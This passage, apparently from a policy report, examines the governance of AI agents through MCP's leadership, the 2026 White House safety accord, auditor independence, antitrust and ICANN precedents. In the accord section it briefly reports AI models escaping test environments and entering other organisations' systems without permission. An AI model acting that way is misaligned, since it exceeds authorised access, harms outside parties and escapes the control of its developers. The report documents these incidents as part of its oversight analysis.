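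The IETF's random selection makes it hard for leaders to choose their own successors, which MCP's leads can do. But a company can improve its chances in the draw by paying more employees to attend meetings. Technology companies already employ people to work on IETF standards full time, and critics say this lets the companies capture the process even though participants officially speak only for themselves. Others say the IETF's confrontational style puts off nonprofit groups.

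Authorship is concentrated too. Research cited by Bucknall and colleagues found that the most influential 10 per cent of contributors wrote 32 to 42 per cent of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. That is three to four times an equal share, but other people still wrote most of the drafts, and writing a draft does not give anyone the power to approve it. The IETF's advantage over the AAIF is that it has a realistic way to replace its leaders. The AAIF could adopt one without copying the rest of the IETF's system.

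### The case for concentrated control

The maintainers defend their small leadership group by saying it gives MCP "a coherent technical vision" while the project grows quickly. A committee trying to satisfy 247 organisations might add every feature its members asked for, or take years to agree on any of them. MCP's maintainers finished the design of the July release in May and gave developers ten weeks to test it, even though it broke some existing software. They also promised that future versions would normally keep a feature for at least twelve months after marking it for removal, which is a useful protection for developers, who have no vote.

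Speed matters most for security. Encrypted web traffic became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. MCP's early login system was introduced in March 2025. In one study, 96.6 per cent of the servers tested had a flaw in the part of that system that registers new applications. The maintainers moved to a replacement that November and marked the old method for removal in July 2026.

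This is decent evidence that a small group can change a specification quickly, but weaker evidence that the change makes users safer, because the old method still works and thousands of developers have to update their own servers. Web encryption spread slowly mainly because certificates were expensive and hard to install, and a faster standards committee would have done little about that. Free certificates, browser warnings and a US government mandate eventually made it common.

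Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated control might help security, or even be necessary for it, but they object that the arrangement has no planned end. The AAIF vetoes expire after three years, but nothing requires MCP's leads to share power once growth slows. The leads could favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors, or decline a security measure that would be costly for their employers.

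Bucknall and colleagues found no case in which the leads had done any of this, but they did not assess whether MCP's results serve its users well. There is some evidence of cooperation: in January 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released a joint extension that lets tools display forms and charts in both companies' products. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutrality for making this possible. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, other maintainers similarly describe MCP as a standard shaped by companies that might otherwise never have met. But both companies wanted the extension, so a proposal that helped a small competitor and hurt Anthropic would be a better test of neutrality.

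### Can people who disagree copy MCP and leave?

The traditional answer to complaints about an open-source project's leaders is that anyone can "fork" the project, meaning copy it and develop the copy separately. MCP's licence allows this. A small travel company, for example, could copy the specification, add the check that OX Security's report prompted, and publish the result under a new name. The legal and technical work might take a few weeks.

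The company would then need hotels to run servers for the new format and the makers of popular assistants to support it, and each group would wait for the other to go first. Nalley has said that MCP succeeded more because the industry agreed to use it than because its ideas were new. If so, a better design would not be enough to replace it. The AI companies best placed to support a rival already support MCP through the AAIF. MCP's leaders can keep their position without a contract like the automatically renewing one that helps Verisign keep control of .com.

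Leaving MCP is still easier than leaving the root zone, because one server can support two formats at once. Developers can also add their own extensions and keep using ordinary MCP with everyone else. Some avoid MCP altogether, such as an AWS team working on Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine text and code), which chose to give agents a command-line program instead of an MCP server. A command-line program works well for a programmer supervising an agent on one computer, but it would not help a hotel that wants thousands of strangers' agents to make bookings.

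The threat to leave is therefore most useful to the companies that already have board seats. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly backed a copy of the protocol, it would have a large audience from the first day, so MCP's leads have good reason to listen to them. A two-person company that left would mostly cut itself off from its customers. The hotel and the traveller are in an even weaker position, because they depend on software that others choose to write.

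## Voluntary AI conduct commitments and outside auditors

MCP lets a hotel's server prompt a traveller to confirm a price, but it cannot make a developer keep a promise that its agents will never spend money without asking. Developers write such promises themselves. On 29 September 2026, at the White House's urging, the American companies Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which some reports call SpaceX, after its parent company) signed a set of joint promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The government backed the accord, but no statute requires anyone to follow it.

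### What the six companies promised

The accord covers frontier models, the most capable ones. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. It looks for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
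2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The clause about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed similar escapes. The accord appears to contain nothing on more ordinary conduct, such as when an agent may spend a customer's money.

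It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. "Minimum internal standards" are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor had examined anything.

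### Who controls the standards and the audits

The companies write the standards themselves and agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones, but the January deadline applies only to each company's internal minimum standards. The reported terms give no role to website owners, users or smaller developers. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, did not sign.

Each company also chooses its auditors and presumably pays them. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the reported terms don't require anyone to publish the results. A hotel deciding whether to admit a company's agents might learn that the company had hired auditors but not what they found.

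The accord names no penalty for a breach. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The task force was sterner in October, when it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force, Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*, so it did not need to spell out the threat.

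The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could bring a case under existing law if a company advertised an independent audit that never took place. It would be much harder for the FTC to act against a company that openly abandoned the accord, because that company would have deceived nobody. The administration could still punish the company informally, for instance by favouring its competitors for government work. The threat of such punishment may make companies behave, but they would have no notice of what counts as a breach and no way to appeal.

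Supporters see the accord as a quick way to get safeguards that Congress might take years to require. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. The vice president likewise praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". According to its text, laws may eventually follow, but Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) expects the United States to stick to self-regulation.

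The voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024 give some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored the companies on public evidence. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent. A low score does not prove neglect, since companies may sensibly keep some security work private, but it does mean that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their word, and the new accord has the same weakness.

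The government secured tougher terms in 1998, when ICANN still needed its recognition and its cooperation over the root zone. The six AI companies already had models and customers when they signed, and the accord gives them nothing that the government could later withhold. The White Paper also required a new corporation with a board, whereas the accord leaves each company to supervise itself. The 1998 arrangement had serious faults, but it created a single body that people could watch, criticise and take to arbitration.

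### What makes an auditor independent

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and then approve them. It could also accept an assignment that left out the main risks, and customers might still read its favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open. Financial auditing has had rules on most of them since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

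| | White House accord | Audit of a company listed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | The AI company | A committee of independent directors |
| Other work for the client | No stated limit | The law bans most consulting, including the design of financial systems |
| Who inspects the auditor | Nobody named | A public oversight board, which can fine or bar audit firms |
| What outsiders see | No stated duty to publish | The auditor's opinion, in the annual report |

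Congress passed the Act after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, so the rules reduce this conflict but do not remove it.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues report an experiment with a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.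 These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI model. But the six companies could copy the main features at little cost by paying into a common fund, letting an outside body assign the auditors and having a second team repeat part of each audit.

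AI auditors also need access that accountants rarely have to request. A company can give an evaluator a few days with a finished model, or weeks with its internal records and the staff who trained the model, and call either one an audit. Desai wants each report to state its scope and limits, and assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start.

Some private standards already cover agents. The professional body for American accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) have combined an established security audit with AIUC's certificate for AI agents. Testers must repeat the technical tests every quarter, which suits products that change often. Small developers may struggle to pay for this, and Desai warns that expensive audits would exclude smaller firms.

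### What competitors may agree on

Competitors who meet to write rules take a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and those harmed can sue for three times their losses. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against the harm to competition, though they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without this analysis.

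Safety is a legitimate reason for a standard, but companies can abuse it. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with recruits to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that influencing a private safety code in this way was not immune from antitrust law. Ten years earlier, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Court had rejected an argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts may weigh how a rule affects competition, but they will not accept the argument that competition itself is dangerous. This is a serious obstacle for AI companies that want to agree to slow development because they think competing to move faster is unsafe.

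Companies can also agree to be too lax. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The agreement grew out of regular technical meetings. If the accord's signatories agreed on minimum controls and promised not to exceed them, they would risk a similar fine.

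Antitrust law sometimes protects outsiders from unfair exclusion too. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wires to a Texas securities dealer. The Supreme Court ruled for the dealer, largely because the exchange had not told him why or heard his side. The Court narrowed that protection in 1985, holding that exclusion without a hearing is not automatically illegal, especially if the group lacks market power or control of something its competitors need. If several large companies jointly shut a developer out of a widely used agent registry, the developer might still have a claim. A claim against a single company like Cloudflare would have less chance, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements.

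Government encouragement is not a defence by itself. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant immunity. Trump's signature on the accord therefore does not exempt what the companies later agree at their meetings from antitrust law.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

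On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

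The subscribers will have to show more than similar public statements. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff has needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors often reach the same view separately. Eleven days after the suit, all four companies signed the White House accord. It concerns audits and internal controls and does not limit what anyone may release, so it gives the subscribers little direct help. The accord's regular meetings could produce better evidence if the companies used them to discuss release dates.

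Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. A company that finds a dangerous flaw may want to warn its competitors at once, but the threat of triple damages could make its lawyers hesitate. A company may also be unwilling to hold back a risky model unless it knows that others will do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Opponents of an exemption argue that existing law already permits most safety standards, and that large companies could use an exemption to keep out smaller ones. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

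Guidance is probably enough for warnings about flaws and for common test methods, which seldom harm customers. It would not protect companies completely, because private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to. But a joint decision to delay new models would deprive customers of something they want, perhaps for a good reason, and the companies making it would profit from reduced competition. If such a delay is necessary, Congress should authorise it by statute, limit how long it lasts and have a public agency supervise it.

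### How a government could license private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments license private regulators. The government would set the required results, and the regulators would compete to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

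1. A legislature sets a target, such as fewer than one unauthorised payment in every 100,000 transactions.
2. Private bodies apply to a public agency for a licence. The agency examines their methods, staff, finances and ties to AI companies, and rejects any body that a developer controls.
3. Each developer signs up with a licensed body. That body writes detailed rules, tests the developer's agents and penalises violations.
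4. The agency tests the private body by running its own unannounced trials on agents the body has approved. About 300,000 trial transactions without an unauthorised payment would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below the target.
5. If too many approved agents fail, the agency fines the private body, suspends it or withdraws its licence. Developers then have a fixed period to move to another body, much as websites had time to replace Symantec's certificates.

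Private regulators could pay for technical staff whom a government might not be able to hire, and could try several methods at once. The main danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and removing bad regulators. Trademark owners have a similar choice under the UDRP, since they pick the provider that hears their complaint.

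That should work reasonably well for unauthorised payments, which are common enough to count, but badly for rare disasters. A lenient body could approve dangerous models for years and keep a perfect record until one caused great harm. So the agency would have to judge the body's methods instead of its results, and would need much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the private sector. A private regulator of frontier models would also have very few clients. If it had six of equal size, it would lose a sixth of its income if one left, which is a strong reason not to offend any of them.

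California considered a voluntary version in Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for a limited term, after reviewing each organisation's plan for testing models and staying independent of the industry. The organisations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their standards. The Attorney General could have removed an organisation that ignored its own plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology.

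A certificate would have given a developer extra legal protection if someone sued over an injury its model had caused. This protection was the bill's incentive for developers to join and also its most questionable part. The developer would have chosen the organisation that certified its model, and a person injured by that model would have had a harder case because of an approval they had no say in. Supporters could answer that the protection would persuade developers to accept outside testing they would otherwise avoid. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in 2025 and appears never to have become law. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed it, has continued to promote the idea under the name "independent verification organizations".

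California passed Senate Bill 53 in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's breach of its own published rules. Companies still write those rules, and the law does not require an outside audit. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. A similar federal law could make the accord's promises enforceable without creating a new class of private regulator.

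### Whether NIST writes its own standards for agents

NIST, the federal standards agency, relies mainly on private standards for agents. Under its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, it planned to support industry-led standards and community-run open protocols, and to do its own research on agents' security and identity. Its concept paper on identity proposed trying out existing standards, including MCP and OAuth, in a demonstration project that would lead to practical guidance. NIST has separately been adapting its catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies use, to cover AI agents.

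The initiative does not appear to have finished a standard for agents yet. Any guidance would be voluntary for private companies, but it could become hard to avoid if federal agencies required their suppliers to follow it or if courts treated compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

NIST's preference for private standards has a basis in a 1995 statute, which requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, instead of writing their own. Under the White House budget office's guidance on that statute, these bodies should be open and balanced, and offer due process and an appeal. MCP would have trouble meeting these criteria because its two lead maintainers can veto any change and nobody can vote them out. Agencies may still use standards from bodies that fall short, but NIST could ask MCP's leaders to accept fixed terms and an independent appeal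 before it recommends the protocol for government use. Federal customers matter to most of the companies on the AAIF's board, so the request would have some influence.

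## Whether ICANN's lessons carry over to AI agents

Some legal scholars defend NIST's preference for private standards. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that such standards are the best realistic way to govern AI, and they cite ICANN as evidence that a private body can govern a contested resource. (Alexander Mueller, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, is not the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller.) But several people with long experience of ICANN doubt that it should be a model for anything.

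### Private standards as the "second-best" choice

Mueller and Yoo assume that no ideal regulator exists. Such a regulator would answer to voters, understand the technology, act quickly and enforce its rules cheaply, but these aims conflict because the procedures that keep a regulator accountable also slow it down. They conclude that critics should compare private standards with real alternatives, by which they mostly mean government regulation. In that comparison, they say, private bodies have four advantages: they can try several approaches at once, know more about the technology, can revise rules faster and can work across borders.

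Much of Mueller and Yoo's evidence comes from earlier technologies. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, grew tired of slow debates at the IETF and helped found a separate standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo argue that TCP/IP beat OSI because the IETF tested working software before approving a standard, while OSI's designers planned an elaborate system in advance.

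Their account is more critical of governments. The United States promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device that gave the police access to messages, and dropped it a few years later after a researcher found serious flaws. European lawmakers had to rework their draft AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. A California bill, vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Within months, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computation, and several commentators said the threshold would already have been out of date.

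These examples make a good case for letting private groups write formats that others can adopt or ignore. A laptop maker could choose whether to use Wi-Fi, and Berners-Lee could leave the IETF. But a registry cannot leave the root zone without losing its business, and an agent's operator cannot choose which company screens the airline's traffic. The argument therefore supports a common format for signed requests much better than it supports Cloudflare's list of trusted bots. ICANN's record also counts against the claim about speed, because it kept its public register of domain owners despite fifteen years of warnings, until a European statute forced a change.

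Mueller and Yoo accept that large companies can capture a standards body by sending more experts and steering the rules against smaller rivals. They reply that companies capture governments too, and cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They also expect chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers to restrain one another because their interests differ. A body could further limit capture by paying for poorer groups to take part, requiring members to disclose conflicts of interest, and insisting on consensus within each group, so that companies could not simply outvote civil society.

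Rivalry among suppliers protects them from one another but does little for the hotel or the traveller. The eight companies with guaranteed seats on the AAIF's board could disagree on every other issue and still prefer to limit everyone else to the ninth. Separate consensus also has a drawback, because it gives industry a veto as well. ICANN's policy council works roughly this way, and registries and registrars can block any proposal there.

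Mueller and Yoo's best answer to the risk of capture is the threat of regulation. ICANN accepted extensive reform when the US government could still refuse to hand over its oversight role, and it refused the sale of .org after California's Attorney General threatened to act. This is a reason to keep a capable government ready to intervene, but it does not show that private standards work well without one.

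### ICANN as an example of Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage fisheries, pastures and other shared resources without handing them to a state or a private owner. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, presents ICANN as a successful example of the rules Ostrom found in such communities. He lists clear boundaries between stakeholder groups, a policy process open to those affected, monitoring through public meetings and regular reviews, and penalties that rise from community pressure to removal of the board. He also says ICANN adapted well to the end of US oversight.

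Harré's evidence is a short description of ICANN's structure with two citations. He gives no data on disputes, capture or how often anyone uses the powers he lists. The community appears never to have removed a director, and in 2025 ICANN's board postponed the regular accountability review. Harré's other example, the Maine lobster fishery, fits much better because lobster fishers police one another, starting with a verbal warning and ending with exclusion from the fishing grounds. Most domain name holders have no such role in ICANN.

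*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Ostrom drew her principles from comparative field studies, looking for features that lasting institutions shared and failed ones lacked. A similar study of ICANN might compare it with AFRINIC, which also had members, elections and written policies but spent about three years without a working board. Harré makes no such comparison, and so shows that ICANN's rules resemble Ostrom's principles, but not that those rules explain ICANN's survival.

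### How far people trust ICANN

Mueller and Yoo support their view of ICANN with a survey from Jongen and Scholte's *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021). Between October 2018 and July 2019, Jongen and Scholte interviewed 529 people active in internet governance and asked how much confidence they had in ICANN's current workings, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). With other researchers, they also surveyed 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal).

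| Group | People surveyed | Average confidence in ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 132 | 3.11 out of 4 |
| ICANN board members | 30 | 3.00 out of 4 |
| Other participants in ICANN | 305 | 2.45 out of 4 |
| People active in internet governance but not in ICANN | 62 | 2.18 out of 4 |
| Political and social leaders | 860, of whom about half gave no opinion | 1.70 out of 3 |

ICANN scored fairly well compared with other institutions. People inside ICANN had more confidence in it than in their own governments' handling of internet policy, though less than in the IETF. The leaders who had an opinion ranked ICANN fifth of fourteen global institutions, slightly ahead of the World Bank and the WTO. Inside ICANN, confidence differed little among business, government and civil society.

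Confidence was lower among people less closely involved in ICANN. Participants from poorer regions trusted it slightly more than those from Europe and North America, but leaders in the Philippines and South Africa, whose support ICANN had not sought, rated their confidence in it at only about 1.3 out of 3. The sample of participants leaves out anyone who had given up and left. The interviews ended before the attempted sale of .org. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because so few people have heard of ICANN.

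Participants' trust is still some evidence of ICANN's legitimacy, because they know how it works. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* reports that the same 467 insiders' confidence in ICANN was linked to many of their answers about its purpose, procedures and performance. But Jongen and Scholte set out to measure belief in ICANN's right to rule, which Buchanan and Keohane distinguish from the right itself. The bakery owner in Lyon who has never heard of ICANN has neither trusted nor authorised it, and satisfied participants cannot do either for the owner.

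People can also trust a body they see as unfair. In *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, Jongen and Scholte (2022) found that most of these insiders saw large inequalities of influence at ICANN, especially between countries and between speakers of different languages. Many thought this was a problem, but apart from inequality between countries, these concerns were not generally associated with lower confidence in ICANN. They infer that insiders are unlikely to insist on reform. A survey of Cloudflare's customers or the AAIF's members would not settle who has a right to govern agents either, because it would leave out small developers whose agents those customers or members had turned away.

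### What Mok and Bekele disagree about

Early in 2026 Chris McElroy, a veteran of several internet governance working groups, posted a list of questions in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. He asked, among other things, whether civil society had been merely "a decorative layer" at ICANN and how AI governance could do better. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford who also sits on ICANN's nominating committee, answered in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*

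Mok argued that ICANN grew out of conditions that no longer exist. The US government wanted to give up managing the domain name system, a small group of respected engineers was ready to take over, and fees on domain names could pay for the work. People also wanted a single internet, whereas most governments and users want a choice of AI systems. He thought people could still learn from ICANN's attempt to share power and make decisions from the bottom up. He found no such attempt in AI governance, where big companies and governments had left no room for civil society.

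Sophia Bekele, whose organisation lost .africa, replied in CircleID on 6 March that the IRP record showed exclusion without remedy. She argued that AI governance therefore needed a new institution that could examine staff misconduct as well as board decisions, hear evidence that procedural rules might keep out, and give poorer countries a share in writing the rules. She also accused Mok of holding up ICANN as a model.

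Mok answered the next day that he had said the opposite. He wrote that ICANN "cannot be a model for AI governance" and that his only point in its favour was that it had included civil society from the beginning. He conceded that on a cynical day he would not entirely object to the word "decorative". Bekele responded on 12 March that a 2024 post by Mok had called ICANN a "potential model", which was a fair point about his earlier view. She added that his article had not mentioned McElroy or shown that it was a reply. But the copy of the article that Crépin-Leblond (2026), in *FW*, sent to a mailing list on 3 March opens with McElroy's name.

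Both therefore reject ICANN as a template. They disagree about how much a place in the discussion is worth without an effective remedy. Bekele is right that it is worth less than ICANN's supporters suggest. But the IRP cases are weak evidence about civil society in particular, because most claimants were companies competing for domains or contracts. ICANN's decision to abolish its public elections is better evidence. Mok's point still matters for AI agents, because a group that can attend meetings can at least find out what a body plans to do and object in public. Nonprofits in the AAIF's working groups can do the same, but they have no outside tribunal comparable to an IRP.

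### Taking part is not the same as authorising

Lu Heng, who runs the internet address company LARUS, makes a more basic objection in CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*. He argues that multistakeholder bodies treat the presence of stakeholders, the people a decision affects, as if it were permission from principals, the people who can authorise it. ICANN's committee for individual users has fifteen members to speak for billions of people. ICANN's 85th public meeting had 2,195 attendees, but sessions averaged only 47 people in the room. Even where members can vote, few do. Turnout was 5.3 per cent at a May 2025 general meeting of RIPE NCC, Europe's address registry.

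Lu has a financial interest in this argument. He wants address registries to stop deciding who may lease or transfer addresses, and he promotes his own address businesses in the same article. AFRINIC's dispute with Cloud Innovation concerned that kind of power. Lu's interest does not make the distinction wrong, and the distinction matches the one between consulting people and giving them a share in the decision.

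His figures are less persuasive than the distinction. Low turnout is a much smaller problem than having no vote, because people who are entitled to vote can turn up when something goes wrong. His remedy also has the fault he criticises. He would leave more decisions to network operators, since they suffer the consequences of bad registry policy, but the users who depend on those operators have not authorised them to make policy either.

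In a comment on the article, Pari Esfandiari agreed that participation alone does not make a body legitimate. She thought such bodies could earn legitimacy through fair representation, accountability, transparency and clear limits on their authority. Lu feared this would encourage them to seek more power and proposed asking what a central body must decide for the network to keep running. This test is useful for an agent registry, which would have to keep names unique and records accurate but would not have to make every operator buy insurance, which Dyson proposes requiring for .agent. But the test is too narrow on its own, because a registry with purely clerical duties could still overcharge customers or cut one off by mistake.

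### Whether public law could supply the missing mandate

In CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, Joanna Kulesza, a law professor in Łódź, objects that private contracts govern the DNS, on which public services and whole economies now depend. She wants ICANN to have the legal duties of a public trustee, but she does not want governments to take it over. Those duties would include fair procedures for applicants, a tribunal that can order binding remedies, and a right to support for applicants from poorer regions, who now depend on ICANN's discretion.

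John Curran, who heads the North American address registry, replied that ICANN already answers to the Empowered Community and takes advice from governments through the GAC. He also worried about how court intervention would affect systems that otherwise run smoothly, citing AFRINIC. Kulesza had used the same case to show that informal norms are fragile. It partly supports both arguments, since AFRINIC's rules could not contain the dispute and the litigation then helped to paralyse the registry.

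Karl Auerbach, one of the directors elected in 2000, had less faith in the Empowered Community. He questioned whether its unusual structure would hold up under California law and said that ICANN had always preferred to have insiders choose other insiders. As a director, he needed an 18-month lawsuit to see ICANN's financial records. The community does have powers over the board, as Curran says, but it has hardly used them, and they are a poor substitute for a remedy that an injured individual could claim.

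Many people would look to governments to supply the missing authority. Sylvain (2015) described growing doubts about whether bodies like ICANN could ever be legitimate without governments, which lead most other global institutions. Defenders of private governance reply that governments have no mandate from the world's users either. A French voter can help remove the French government but not the American or Chinese one, and many governments do not face free elections. The Internet Governance Project's *The debate over multistakeholderism* (2024) adds that states would bring their territorial rivalries into a system that has to work everywhere. In the project's *The power to govern ourselves* (2024), Milton Mueller presents the internet's developers, users and providers as a community that can govern itself across borders.

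This reply is a strong objection to letting a group of governments run the root zone, but it does not give a private body the mandate that those governments lack. It is also much weaker against national laws that apply only within a country's own territory. Such laws are easier to reconcile with AI than with the DNS because, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, AI systems can meet different requirements in different countries and still work, whereas domain names need worldwide coordination. For example, France could require anyone who blocks agents from French websites to give reasons without changing how agents work in Brazil.

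### One root and many points of control

AI has no equivalent of the DNS's single root. Milton Mueller (2015) called the functions that include managing that root one of the internet's few centralised points of control. Commenting on McElroy's questions in CircleID, Mark Datysgeld argued that AI is unlikely to develop a similar point of control, because people can copy an open model, retrain it and run it on their own computers. That is a good point about models, but an agent also has to deal with other people's systems. Even if a developer runs a copied model at home, the agent still has to get past Cloudflare to open many websites and use a format that a hotel's software understands.

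AI agents have no single root like the one ICANN manages, which strengthens the case for private rules where people have a real choice. If operators can put their agents on .com names or move between competing registries, each registry needs less authority to set its own terms. But without a root, it is harder to justify a private body that nobody can avoid. ICANN can argue that someone has to keep the one list of top-level domains for names to work reliably. Cloudflare cannot make that argument, because it screens traffic for almost a quarter of websites as a result of winning customers, and the web would still work if many companies shared that job.

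### Names that do nothing and agents that act

A domain name only directs people to a website, which has made it easier for ICANN to leave most conduct to courts and police. An agent can spend money, delete files or sign a contract. A body that names agents will find it harder to stay out of what they do, because a reliable name does little to help a user whose agent has emptied their bank account.

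This weakens the case for private rule over conduct. Someone has to decide how large a payment an agent may make without asking, or how many honest customers a fraud filter may wrongly refuse. These decisions determine who bears losses, and engineers have no special right to make them. Mueller and Yoo similarly point out that tests for bias in AI involve judging how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. Narrow rules need less authority. Few people would object if a private body required agents to sign their requests in a common format or blocked agents that steal passwords.

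### Slow disputes and instant harm

The disputes over .africa and .web lasted for years, while an agent can place thousands of fraudulent orders before anyone notices. That strengthens the case for letting private bodies act first, since courts and legislatures can't stop an attack within seconds. Phishing is a closer precedent than .web, because registrars already suspend phishing sites before any independent panel reviews them.

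Speed does not entitle private bodies to make final decisions, and it makes leaving them unsupervised riskier, because a mistaken block can spread as quickly as an attack. Mueller and Yoo's argument about slow legislatures applies to writing detailed technical rules. A legislature could leave those rules to others and still pass a short, durable law that permits emergency blocks, requires reasons for them and guarantees an independent review within days.

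### A public founding grant and none

ICANN's original authority was weak, but the White Paper set out the terms in advance, and the government kept contracts that it could refuse to renew. Cloudflare, the AAIF and MCP's two lead maintainers have no comparable public mandate and no founding bargain that outsiders can hold them to. This weakens their case more than any other difference from ICANN does.

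Cloudflare can say that each website's owner has authorised it, which is a reasonable basis for enforcing that owner's choice of visitors but a weaker one for removing a bot from a list used across millions of sites, most of whose owners have never considered the bot. Defenders could also argue that having no founding government is an advantage, because the special American role in ICANN caused it years of diplomatic trouble. But Cloudflare and the Linux Foundation are American too, so the United States can regulate them directly, while other governments have no equivalent of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee through which to object. A legislature could impose public terms on these bodies, though with less leverage than the United States had over ICANN in 1998.
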